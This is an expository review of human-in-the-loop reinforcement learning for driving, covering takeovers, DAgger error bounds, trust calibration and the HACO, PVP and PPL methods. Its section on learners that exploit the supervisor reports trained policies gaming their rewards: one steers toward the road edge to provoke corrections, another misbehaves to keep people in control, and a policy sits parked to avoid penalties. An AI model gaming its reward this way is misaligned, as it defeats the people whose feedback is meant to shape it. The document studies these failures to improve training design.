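# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for safety-critical transport: scalable feedback and trust calibration

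## How people guide the training of a vehicle's control policy

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning trains a control program by trial and error while people watch and take over, correct it or judge its behavior. In transport, the program may steer a car, drive a train, fly an aircraft or help direct traffic. A half-trained program makes bad mistakes that can kill people, so there is good reason to involve a person from the start. Three problems remain open. Training takes a lot of people's time, which is expensive. People who later work or travel with the trained system have to judge when to intervene. The system will also eventually encounter conditions that were not in its training.

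### A session in a driving simulator

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) shows the basic arrangement. A person sat at a simulator with both hands on a steering wheel while a learning program drove a virtual car among other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. When a crash looked close, the person pressed a paddle beside the wheel, used the wheel and pedals to drive the car out of danger, and then let the program resume. A session lasted about 50 minutes and 30,000 time steps, or roughly ten decisions a second. On average, the person drove for 8,316 of those steps and intervened less often as the session went on. Tested alone on 50 road scenes outside its training set, the program reached the destination in 83 percent of attempts. That figure is an average over only three training sessions, with one person in each.

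The field's vocabulary fits this scene closely. The *state* is the information available to the program at one time step: here the car's speed, heading and distance from the road's edge, the route to the destination, and 240 distance readings to nearby vehicles. The *action* is the steering, acceleration or braking that follows. The *policy* is the learned function that turns what a vehicle senses into a control action or, in some systems, a planned path. The person watching is the *supervisor*. A *takeover* is the moment, and the stretch after it, when the supervisor's action replaces the policy's, and the *takeover rate* is the share of time steps in which the supervisor is in control, about 28 percent in these sessions. In symbols, the car carries out

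a = I · a(human) + (1 − I) · a(policy),

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, used the same switch in a simulator study with 40 participants.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs a *reward*, a number that scores each step. For the rival programs in their comparison, Li and colleagues rewarded forward progress and speed, added 20 points for arriving, and counted a cost of 1 for each collision. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

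r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full amount. The *value* of an action in a given state is the average return from taking that action and then following the policy. Reinforcement learning estimates these values from experience and shifts the policy towards actions with high values.

In the supervised sessions, the program learned a *proxy value* from takeovers, without receiving a reward of this kind. The proxy value is a score for actions. When the supervisor takes over, the score rises for the supervisor's action and falls for the action the policy was about to take.

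### Why copying and trial and error both fall short

An alternative is *imitation learning*. Engineers record a competent driver and fit a policy that picks the driver's action in each recorded state, so nobody has to risk a crash during training. But the policy never copies the driver exactly. A slight steering error puts the car nearer the kerb than the driver ever went. A good driver's recordings seldom show how to get back from there, so the next error is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error. Wu and colleagues also point out that a policy can hardly outperform the person it copies.

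Li and colleagues trained a policy by plain copying from an hour of expert driving, about 36,000 steps, in which 98 percent of trips succeeded. The policy completed 1 percent of its test trips. This shows that excellent examples can produce a very poor driver, but an hour is very little data, and the result does not show how well copying would work with thousands of hours.

A program trained by trial and error, by contrast, learns to recover from mistakes on its own because it makes them constantly. In the same comparison, the most successful trial-and-error program completed 82 percent of test trips, almost the same as the supervised one. However, it needed a million steps and committed about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with about 30 in the supervised sessions. Those violations would rule out training this way on a road, although in a simulator they only use computing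 time.

Li and colleagues consider it intractable to write one reward function that teaches a vehicle to overtake, yield, stop in an emergency and negotiate with other road users. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that even a reward that looks well defined can lead to unexpected behaviour once a program optimises it hard enough. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a loop collecting reward and never completed its task. Similarly, a car that loses points for collisions and gains little for progress could score well by standing still.

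### Four ways to guide a learner

People can supply information missing from the recordings and the reward by demonstrating the task, taking over from the policy, or rating or ranking its behavior. These methods differ in how much skill and attention they require, and in whether anyone keeps the vehicle safe during the process.

Demonstrations require more skill from a person than other forms of feedback. In Taylor's example, a pilot can show a program how to fly a plane, while a layperson can only say whether a flight looked good or which of two flights looked better. A demonstration gives the learner a complete action for every state along the way, but it covers only the states a skilled operator gets into. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

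A takeover is a demonstration that starts only when the person thinks it necessary. It shows that the policy's action was unacceptable and that another action was better. The absence of a takeover is a weak sign that the supervisor found the policy's actions tolerable. The drawback is the constant attention that supervision requires. The supervisor in the simulator drove for little more than a quarter of the session but had to pay attention for all of it. Wu and colleagues report that long supervision exhausts people and that training has to slow down to match human reactions. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a study of real-world driving, likewise describes continuous oversight as a heavy demand on operators that complicates large-scale use.

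Takeovers are also imprecise. People react late, so the supervisor may take the wheel just as the policy has begun to correct itself, and training then counts a good action as a fault. The supervisor's habits also shape the policy. Li and colleagues found that people tend to intervene by slowing the car, and that the resulting policies drove slowly and yielded too often at intersections.

Rating takes much less effort. The person watches a stretch of driving and scores it, or simply approves or disapproves. This feedback indicates how good the stretch was, but not what would have been better. In ranking, the person compares two or more stretches, and each comparison yields a *preference label*, a record that a person, rule or model judged one behaviour better than another in the same situation. A program can then fit a reward function to the labels and use it for ordinary reinforcement learning.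 A comparison of two stretches contains at most one bit of information, so a learner may need a great many comparisons. They are easy to collect, though, because the person can work at a desk. Training also need not wait for the person's answer, which Kaufmann and colleagues consider key to practicality.

*HAIM-DRL* (2024), another study of driving with human guidance, points out that a learner given only suggestions or judgements explores without sufficient safeguards. Kaufmann and colleagues also report the concern that a program may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, producing behaviour that looks better than it is. Ratings and rankings therefore suit simulators and recorded driving, where the learner's mistakes cannot hurt anyone. A vehicle that learns on the road needs a person or system that can stop it.

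### Supervision after training

Some experiments use a *simulated supervisor*, a program that stands in for the person during training. A program can do this because a supervisor's job in training is fairly narrow, which is to prevent crashes and produce data that improve the policy. Supervisors of vehicles in service take over to protect people, and the policy may not change as a result. They include pilots monitoring an autopilot and drivers of cars with *partial automation*, in which the system steers and brakes while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. Some driverless vehicles have *remote assistance*, in which distant staff advise the vehicle while it keeps control of itself.

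In a test car, one person can both teach the control policy and keep the car safe. Suppose a lorry drifts across the lane marking and the test driver takes the wheel. The car logs a *disengagement*, which is any end to automated driving, whether caused by the person or the system. Engineers can later add those few seconds to the training data. But the two jobs conflict. A teacher would sometimes let the policy get into mild difficulty so that it can learn to recover, while a careful test driver would take over sooner. Takeover records from the road therefore contain precautions as well as corrections, and it can be hard to tell them apart afterwards.

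Whether a person supervising a vehicle in service steps in at the right time depends partly on how much they trust it. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is the person's behavior, in this case whether they leave the system in control. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A driver may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may be too busy to watch a system that needs watching. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two failures of reliance. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help, commonly after false alarms.

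*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Undertrust is harder to isolate. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 briefly shown photographs and saw an automatic detector's answer after giving their own. The students then chose whether a cash-like prize should depend on their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own. But when asked for their reasons in one experiment, only 23 percent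 of participants said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Participants gave other reasons for most of this disuse, so inferring trust from their choices alone would have overestimated the role of distrust.

Trust is easy to confuse with reliance. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, define trust as a willingness to accept and rely on a system's suggestions, so their definition already includes reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a recommendation. They also object that calibration assumes someone can establish whether the system was right. That is easier in driving than in most decisions, because a car either stays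 in its lane or leaves it. But when a driver takes over, nobody can check whether the car was right, because nobody sees what it would have done.

Lee and See distinguish calibration from *specificity*, which is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust is about right on average can still trust the car too much at roadworks and too little on an empty motorway.

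### Testing a policy

Roadworks are also a problem for the policy because they can cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in its training and those it meets later. The policy can cause the shift itself, as when one that copies a human driver wanders towards the kerb, or the world can change through new streets, snow or unfamiliar local driving habits. Li and colleagues ran a small test of the second kind in CARLA, another driving simulator, by training in one virtual town and testing in another. Their supervised policy completed 35 percent of test trips, as did a policy trained by trial and error. The gap between that and the earlier 83 percent cannot be attributed entirely to the new town, since the CARLA policy used a different kind of input and trained for only 8,000 steps.

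Whether such weaknesses show up depends on the type of test. In an *open-loop test*, engineers play back a recording, compute the policy's action at each moment and compare it with what the human driver did. This is cheap and safe, and it can use real road data. But the policy's actions don't affect the recording. If the policy steers slightly to the left, the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position, so the error cannot grow. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's actions change what it sees next, so a policy that agrees with the recorded driver almost everywhere could still leave the road. If a supervisor can take the wheel during the test, the results also reflect the supervisor's corrections. Li and colleagues tested their policy in a closed loop without a supervisor.

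No single kind of study covers the effort of giving feedback, trust and unfamiliar conditions together. Most of the sources below address one of the three directly.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers examine | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Limits on errors or failures, given assumptions about the supervisor | Cost of feedback |
| Simulator experiments | Crashes, completed trips and human effort during training | Cost of feedback |
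| Real-vehicle trials | Whether the same training works with real sensors and real delays | Cost of feedback, and the shift from simulator to road |
| Trust experiments | Drivers' stated trust and their actual takeovers | Trust calibration |
| Studies of professional operators | When controllers, dispatchers and pilots accept or override automation | Trust calibration |
| Benchmark tests | Driving in scenes or conditions absent from training | Unfamiliar conditions |
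| Records from public roads | Disengagements, crashes and the work of human supervisors | Unfamiliar conditions, and the cost of supervision in service |

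## What can be proved about learning from takeovers

Most proofs in this area bound either how much worse the trained policy performs than the person who taught it, or how often the vehicle fails while that person is supervising. Much of the difficulty arises because a low failure rate under supervision does not imply that the policy will perform well once supervision ends.

### How small errors grow

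Compounding error, the drift towards the kerb that spoils a copied policy, has a simple upper limit. Suppose a trip lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, so the worst possible trip costs T. On the expert's own trips, the copied policy would pick a different action in a fraction e of the steps. Until its first error, the policy visits the same states as the expert. After that it could be anywhere, and in the worst case it loses every remaining step. The first error can come at any of T steps, with an average chance of at most e at each, and it costs at most T. Compared with the expert, the policy's extra cost is therefore at most

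e × T × T = eT².

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the trip length. For an error rate of e = 0.01 per decision and a trip of T = 100 decisions, about ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the upper limit eT² is 100. That is also the loss on the worst possible trip, so the limit gives no information.

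A policy can do this badly if it always errs on the first step and never again in any state the expert visits. Its average error is then exactly 1 in 100, but it may lose the whole trip. Errors spread evenly over the trip do less damage. A policy that errs with probability 0.01 at each step and can never recover loses about 37 steps on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a milder example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In testing, it has only its own last prediction to use. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with the single mistake one might expect from a 1 percent error rate.

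### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the data missing from the expert's recordings. The expert drives first, and a program fits a policy to the recordings. Then the policy drives while the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, fits a new policy, and repeats. Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy copied from the expert's laps kept falling off, and extra laps didn't help because they were much alike. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled steps each.

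The proof compares a trip driven entirely by the learner with one driven entirely by the expert. Hand the last step to the expert, then the last two, and so on until the expert drives the whole way. Each change matters only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step, which happens in a fraction e of the learner's states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. Adding up the T changes gives

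extra cost ≤ u × e × T.

With u = 1 and the same e and T, the limit falls from 100 to 1. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T.

That improvement depends on several conditions. Mistakes must be recoverable, so that u stays small. A wobble on an empty motorway is recoverable, but pulling out in front of a lorry may not be. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u approaches T and the limit returns to 100. The two error rates are also measured in different states. The learner gets into odder situations than the expert, and the right action there may be harder to learn, so e may well be higher for DAgger. The proof also requires a fitting method whose average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues guarantee this for strongly convex losses, roughly those shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Deep neural networks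 generally don't meet that condition.

Ross and colleagues also prove versions of the bounds for finite data, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, is a little too harsh when it describes the bounds as resting on such assumptions "rather than guaranteeing finite-data performance". However, the number of rounds in those versions grows with u²T², which is on the order of 10,000 for a 100-step trip even when u is 1. The racing game needed 15 rounds, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much labelling a real project would require.

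Later work has also questioned whether copying is so much worse. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed copying with logarithmic loss, a training objective that heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The amount of data needed for a given total error grows only in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the class of policies includes the expert's, and one policy serves every time step. They prove that interaction with the expert cannot improve on this without further assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, by contrast, shows that the error can grow with T² even if the learner may query the expert in the states it visits. Foster and colleagues attribute the difference to that paper letting policies follow a separate rule at each time step. Their own setting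 is closer to driving, where the right response to a red light does not depend on how long ago the trip began.

The results are worse, though, for continuous actions such as steering and braking. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a copied policy's error can grow exponentially with trip length, even in a stable system. It also finds that expert data with good coverage avoid the problem, and takeovers can supply some of that coverage because they include recoveries. The paper reports preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid the problem without such data. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with the length of the run when they trained a simulated walker with continuous actions. Exponential growth in error is therefore possible but not inevitable for a given vehicle.

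### Who is driving during training

DAgger in its basic form leaves a half-trained policy at the controls while the expert only makes notes. On a road that would be reckless. Takeovers remove much of the danger, but they also change which policy is producing the results. Li and colleagues and Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, both write the switch between learner and person as a single mixed policy:

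π_mixed(a|s) = π_learner(a|s) × [1 − I(s,a)] + π_human(a|s) × G(s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and I is the takeover switch defined earlier, which equals 1 for any action the person would reject. G(s) is the probability that the learner proposes such an action.

Suppose the learner makes a fatal steering error with probability 0.01 at each step, and the supervisor catches 99 of every 100 errors. Over 100 steps, the mixed policy crashes about 1 percent of the time, while the learner alone crashes about 63 percent of the time. The learner alone will also reach states that never occurred in training, because the supervisor stepped in before the car got there.

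The learner's value estimates have the same defect, since they reflect outcomes with a human there to help. Li and colleagues found that without a penalty for causing takeovers, the policy learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road. A takeover there raised its proxy value, but nobody took over during testing.

DAgger also allows the expert to act for part of the time in training, which changes the states the learner sees. Ross and colleagues showed that if the expert acts at random with probability β per step on a trip of T steps, the distribution of states differs from the one the learner would produce alone by at most 2Tβ, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. This limit is useful only when the expert acts in fewer than one step in T, or 1 percent of steps on a 100-step trip. In the simulator sessions described earlier, the person drove for 28 percent of the time. The formula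 does not strictly apply to those sessions, because people don't take over at random, but it suggests that supervised driving may reveal little about unsupervised driving.

One remedy is to measure how well the learner performs alone during training. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robot arm by reserving periods without automatic assistance and lengthening them when the arm does well. A person can still stop the arm. Doing the same with a car would need a simulator or a closed track.

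### Failures while the person is watching

It is easier to prove something about safety during training, because the person is part of the system. An appendix by Li and colleagues limits F, the expected number of unsafe steps under the mixed policy, with later ones discounted by γ. Let h be the largest chance, in any state, that the person's own action is unsafe. Let m measure how often the person fails to stop an unsafe action by the learner, and K the range of actions the person tolerates. The theorem states that

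F ≤ [h + m + γh²K / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

The algebra appears to contain an error, because the line before this result leads to h in the last term, not h². If h and m are both 0.01, K is 1 and γ is 0.99, the printed formula gives a limit of about 3, while the corrected one gives 101. F cannot exceed 100 at this discount factor, so the corrected limit adds no information.

A shorter argument, which is not in the appendix, rescues the conclusion. An unsafe action reaches the car only if the learner proposes it and the person lets it through, or if the person takes over and does something unsafe. The chance of either is at most h + m in every state, so

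F ≤ (h + m) / (1 − γ),

or 2 with the same numbers. This requires m to be the probability that the learner proposes an unsafe action and the person misses it. Li and colleagues instead define m by the size of the set of unsafe actions that the person would miss. A learner could choose from a very small set again and again.

In either version, the limit depends on the person's errors, so it would be the same for a good learner and a terrible one if h and m did not change. In practice, m probably would change, since a worse learner gives the supervisor more errors to catch. The assumption that h and m have the same ceiling in every state is also hard to meet. A lorry cutting in leaves less time to react than a slow drift out of lane, and the worst state determines the limit for the whole session.

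### How far one correction should reach

A takeover corrects one moment, but the learner would probably have repeated the mistake for several more steps. Cai and colleagues therefore predict where the car would have gone if the learner had kept repeating the rejected action. At each of the next L predicted states, they add a preference label that ranks the person's action above the learner's.

Their Theorem 4.1 limits how far the learner's return can fall below the person's. In simplified form,

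gap = O(√(optimisation error + label error) + state mismatch).

The O means "at most a constant times". Optimisation error is how much worse the learner fits the labels than the person's own policy would. State mismatch is the difference between the states in the preference data and those the learner visits when acting alone. Label error arises because the person acted only in the first state, but the method treats the same action as right in the predicted states.

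If the learner is heading for a parked van and the supervisor steers sharply left, a sharp left is probably still correct two tenths of a second further along the predicted path. A second further on, the car might need to brake, or might already have hit the van. A larger L covers more of the states the learner would get into, which reduces state mismatch, but it also produces more wrong labels. An intermediate length should therefore work best, and in simulated driving Cai and colleagues found that the best length was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

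The theorem does not include L, so it does not prove that one error falls and the other rises as L increases. That argument is plausible and the simulator results support it. The best length could easily differ between a motorway and a car park. The full version of the theorem also has a term that remains even when all three errors are zero. This term grows with how much more likely the policies make some actions than others. At the setting used in the experiments, it makes the limit uninformative once a policy can make one action roughly 8,000 times as likely as another, which is quite possible when the choice is between a slight correction and full steering lock.

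The comparison is with the person's own driving, including its faults. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

### Supervisors who make mistakes

Part of the guarantee still holds if the supervisor is a mediocre driver. Suppose the person allows an action only if it would leave the car at most a small amount d worse off than the person's own action, assuming the person drove from then on. An identity that Li and colleagues use in their proof then implies that the mixed policy's return is at most d / (1 − γ) below the person's. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 1 point of return. The mixed policy can also do better than the person if the learner proposes better actions and the person accepts them. The guarantee requires supervisors to judge accurately how well they can recover, which matters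 more here than driving skill. Supervisors who overestimate this ability will allow actions that leave the car more than d worse off.

Lin and colleagues describe another approach, called RLIF, that ignores what the person does after taking over. It gives the learner a negative reward when a takeover begins, which relaxes the assumption that the corrections are nearly optimal. If the reward is −1 at the start of each takeover and 0 otherwise, the return is minus the discounted number of takeovers, so the best policy is the one that the person interrupts least. Someone who drives poorly but recognizes danger well could therefore still give useful feedback.

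A policy that is never interrupted may still drive badly. If the supervisor tolerates a parked car, a policy that stays parked gets the best possible score, 0. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a single run of their method. With a constant takeover penalty instead of their graded one, the car stayed at its starting point in testing. They attribute this to badly timed takeovers. Discarding the corrections therefore makes the timing of takeovers more important, and that timing depends on the supervisor's attention and trust.

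### What an untouched step means

A learner that receives a penalty at each takeover and nothing otherwise treats the absence of a takeover as approval. But a person takes over only if they are paying attention and doubt what the policy is doing. If either condition fails, a bad action draws no penalty, and the learner can't distinguish it from a good one.

The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from any of the papers above. Two supervisors watch the same policy for 1,000 steps. The policy's action is faulty in 100 of those steps and sound in the other 900. Each takeover lasts one step. One supervisor is alert and wary, and the other is tired or has come to trust the policy.

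| | Wary supervisor | Trusting or tired supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions stopped, out of 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Sound actions interrupted, out of 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Takeovers in total | 180 | 39 |
| Untouched steps | 820 | 961 |
| Faulty share of untouched steps | 1.2% | 7.3% |

A step without a takeover is six times as likely to contain a fault under the second supervisor as under the wary one. But half of the wary supervisor's takeovers are false alarms, compared with less than a quarter of the second supervisor's. Giving both supervisors' records the same weight in training will therefore lead to errors in interpreting both.

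The missed faults also raise the earlier bounds. If the learner keeps every action that passed without a takeover and copies every correction, it retains 10 faults per 1,000 steps under the wary supervisor and 70 under the other. On the same states, e is then 0.01 or 0.07, so with u = 1 the bound on extra cost over 100 steps is 1 or 7. The value of m in the bound on failures during training is also seven times as high under the other supervisor.

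The two columns could also describe one person early and late in a session. The takeover rate would drop from 18 percent to 3.9 percent although the policy had not improved. If the policy did improve, the person might reasonably relax and then miss the rarer remaining faults, which the learner still needs feedback on. The driver experiments discussed later address whether trust changes this way. A falling takeover rate is therefore weak evidence of learning unless someone also tests the policy alone, as Li and colleagues did.

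Takeover records can't show whether a person missed faults because of trust or fatigue. A person who watches constantly but doubts only 30 percent of the faults stops as many as one who watches 30 percent of the time and doubts every fault they see. Shorter sessions would mainly help the second person. *Physical AI* describes Sirius, a robot-learning method that uses the history of interventions to approximate trust and weight its training data. This makes the link between trust and takeovers explicit, but the history alone does not reveal whether the trust was deserved.

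The way researchers run a session can reduce the problem. Cai and colleagues displayed the car's predicted path and told participants to intervene if it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, so a decision not to intervene had a fairly definite meaning. Their sessions also lasted only about 12 minutes. But the five participants began each session by driving the car themselves and handed over control when they felt safe, so trust influenced the data from the start.

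How the person supervises also matters. In another single run by Li and colleagues, the person intervened less often and drove for longer each time, and the policy's success rate was 40 percent instead of 83. The drop is large, but one run could be a fluke, and nobody measured trust.

A rested person could check for this directly by reviewing a random sample of untouched steps afterwards. In the example, a sample of 100 such steps would contain about one fault if drawn from the wary supervisor's record and about seven if drawn from the other's. The review takes extra human time, but it can be done at a desk. Simulated supervisors do not have the problem in this form, because a program that follows a fixed takeover rule does not get tired or come to trust the policy. Experiments that use only simulated supervisors therefore cannot show how much the bias matters with people.

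## Simulator experiments in which a person takes over the controls

Researchers have trained driving policies on takeovers by real people in simulators, then tested the policies without a person to take over. Three of these methods, HACO, PVP and PPL, come from overlapping teams that include Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou. The teams trained and tested all three in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts with traffic and obstacles, and kept the test scenes out of training. None of the methods gives the policy a programmed reward, so it can learn what good driving is only from the person.

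### HACO: a score for actions and a cost for takeovers

Li and colleagues call the method behind their 50-minute sessions HACO, short for Human-AI Copilot Optimization. It trains the policy to maximise

proxy value + entropy − expected takeover cost.

Takeovers change the proxy value Q directly. In addition, at every step, the program moves the score of the action the car carried out towards

γ × [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)].

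Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action the policy might choose there, and α is a weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the reward for the current step, but HACO has none. The formula carries the effect of a correction back to earlier steps, so a person's swerve around a traffic cone also changes the scores of actions taken while approaching the cone.

The logarithm comes from the *entropy* term. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions, so including this term keeps the policy trying new ones. A policy that narrowed its choices to a few actions too early would seldom reach the states where the person's actions had high scores, so those scores would have little influence on the rest of the drive.

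The takeover cost depends on how far the policy and the person disagreed. An action in MetaDrive is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet. If θ is the angle between the policy's arrow and the person's, then

cost = 1 − cos θ.

If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the person only turns the wheel, the angle is 90 degrees and the cost is 1. If the person brakes in a straight line instead, the cost is 2. The cost is close to 0 when the two actions are nearly identical, so a late takeover adds little cost if the policy has already begun to correct itself. The flat penalty that left the car at its starting point was the same however similar the two actions were.

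HACO applies the cost only at the first step of a takeover, because the person objected to the policy's action at that step. After that, the person is driving and the policy's proposed actions no longer affect the car.

However, the angle does not reflect how strong an action is. If the policy brakes gently and the person brakes hard, the angle between their actions is zero, so the cost is zero and the policy is not penalised for causing the takeover. The proxy value is still higher for the harder braking.

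The resulting policy completed 83 percent of its test trips, with about five times as many safety violations per trip as the human expert (0.79 against 0.16). Li and colleagues emphasise how much safer the training was, with about 30 crashes against 2,770 for the best-scoring program that learned from a reward. But that program trained for a million steps, while HACO trained for 30,000. Per 1,000 steps, the supervised car crashed about once and the unsupervised one 2.8 times. Most of the reduction therefore came from the shorter training, and a smaller part from a lower crash rate. The per-step comparison slightly understates HACO's advantage, because the unsupervised average includes many steps late in training, when that program could already drive. Even so, the supervised car crashed 30 times in 50 minutes, or once every 100 seconds, which would be unacceptable in any road test.

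Two older methods that copy the person's actions during takeovers did worse, even though both started from 30,000 steps of recorded human driving. Human-Gated DAgger completed 4 percent of test trips, and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which gives takeover steps extra weight, completed 64 percent. Li and colleagues ran each method only once because human time was scarce.

### Learners that exploit the supervisor

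HACO fails without the takeover cost. The version that Li and colleagues trained without it headed for the road's edge and completed none of its test trips.

When the person steers the car back onto the road, training raises the score of that recovery and passes part of the increase back to the steps that led to it, including steering toward the edge. Staying in the lane brings no such increase, so heading for the edge can end up with a higher score than ordinary driving.

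This was a single run, but Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) saw the same behaviour with a different design in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. The obvious way to turn takeovers into a reward is to give +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action they rejected. The −1 is hard to use because reinforcement learning estimates an action's value from the state that followed it, and the rejected action never happened. Testing that action afterwards could cause the crash the person prevented.

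That leaves only the +1 for steps under human control. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that kept the person driving forever would collect

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100,

while a policy that never needed help would collect nothing. In a preliminary experiment, for which Peng and colleagues give no figures, the policy duly misbehaved so that people would keep control. It learned nothing useful however much they helped.

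Reversing the sign removes this incentive but brings back the problem of the parked car, which also avoids takeovers. A designer who uses takeovers as the only reward therefore has to guard against one of these two failures.

### PVP: fixed scores of +1 and −1

Peng and colleagues avoided the missing next state by setting the scores directly. Their method, proxy value propagation or PVP, first appeared in 2023. At each step of a takeover it minimises

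[Q(s, a_human) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_policy) + 1]²,

which pulls the score of the person's action towards +1 and that of the rejected action towards −1. Neither term involves a next state. PVP also minimises the following term over all steps, which is how untouched steps get a score:

[Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′)]².

Suppose the best action in some state has a score of 1. With γ at 0.99, the step leading to that state gets 0.99 and the step before it gets about 0.98. Ten steps before that state, or one second at ten steps a second, the score is 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90.

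The arithmetic assumes that the policy would now act as the person did. PVP's driving version builds on an algorithm called TD3, which uses the score of the policy's current action instead of the maximum score over all actions. As long as the policy still prefers the rejected action, TD3 passes a score near −1 back to the steps that led to the danger, so those steps get a low score until the policy has learned the recovery, and a high one afterward.

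That could create an odd preference for places where people have intervened, since nothing moves the score away from zero on a stretch of road far from any takeover. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two trips entirely by themselves, which would give ordinary driving some +1 labels too.

PVP also draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from the policy's own driving. Without this balance, the policy sometimes lost the ability to pull away from a standstill, although the person had shown it several times, because thousands of others outnumbered those few steps. In CARLA, removing the balance cut the success rate from 73 to 33 percent. In MetaDrive, removing the term that passes scores between steps cut the success rate from 86 to 22 percent. Each reduced version had only one run.

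The full PVP method reached a success rate of 86 percent (0.857) after 40,000 steps with a keyboard. This is barely distinguishable from HACO's 83 percent, because with 50 test trips, chance alone typically moves a success rate in this range by about 5 points. The person also drove for 14,600 steps, well above the 8,316 steps in HACO's original sessions, so these two figures don't show that PVP needs less human effort. The keyboard sessions had about 77 crashes, a slightly higher rate per step than unsupervised TD3 had over a million steps. A session with a steering wheel had 12, so the choice of input device may matter a good deal for safety in training.

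Peng and colleagues also reported results from the best checkpoint in each experiment, the saved version of the policy with the highest test score. This makes results look better than they are. If ten saved versions each had a true success rate of 80 percent and made 50 test trips, the best would score about 89 percent on average. They did this for every method they compared, so it affects the ranking less than the absolute numbers. Li and colleagues do not describe choosing results this way.

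### PPL: showing where the car is heading

PVP applies a correction to the steps that led to the takeover. Predictive preference learning (PPL), from Cai and colleagues, instead applies it to the steps ahead on the car's predicted path. The program updates this path every ten steps, or once per simulated second, and shows it on screen as green dots if it is safe and red dots if it ends in a collision. A person who objects to the path drives for the next ten steps.

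Training then combines two objectives. One copies the person's actions during the takeover. The other uses the preference labels for the current state and the next L predicted states. For each label, the program minimises

−log σ(β × [log π(a_human|s) − log π(a_policy|s)]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. If the policy is equally likely to take either action, the result is 0.69. If the person's action is ten times as likely, it falls to 0.58. The program can therefore improve its score by making the person's action more likely, the rejected action less likely, or both.

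PPL doesn't estimate future values, so a coming takeover can't make an earlier action look attractive. But with L set to 4, a correction covers only 0.4 seconds of predicted driving, while PVP can pass a correction back through all the driving that led up to it.

After 10,000 steps supervised by a real person, PPL completed 76 percent of test trips, compared with 46 percent for PVP. The person drove for 2,900 steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP. A PPL session took 12 minutes. At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps would take almost 17 minutes, which suggests that the simulation ran somewhat faster than real time. Cai and colleagues trained each method five times, so this comparison is more reliable than those based on single runs.

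With a simulated supervisor, PPL reached 81 percent. That supervisor was a neural network which had itself trained for 20 million steps. It took over when the predicted path included a crash, left the road, or was too slow. Cai and colleagues used it to test the parts of PPL separately:

| Training objective | Test success |
|---|---|
| Copying takeovers only | 42% |
| Preference labels only | 4% |
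| Both | 81% |

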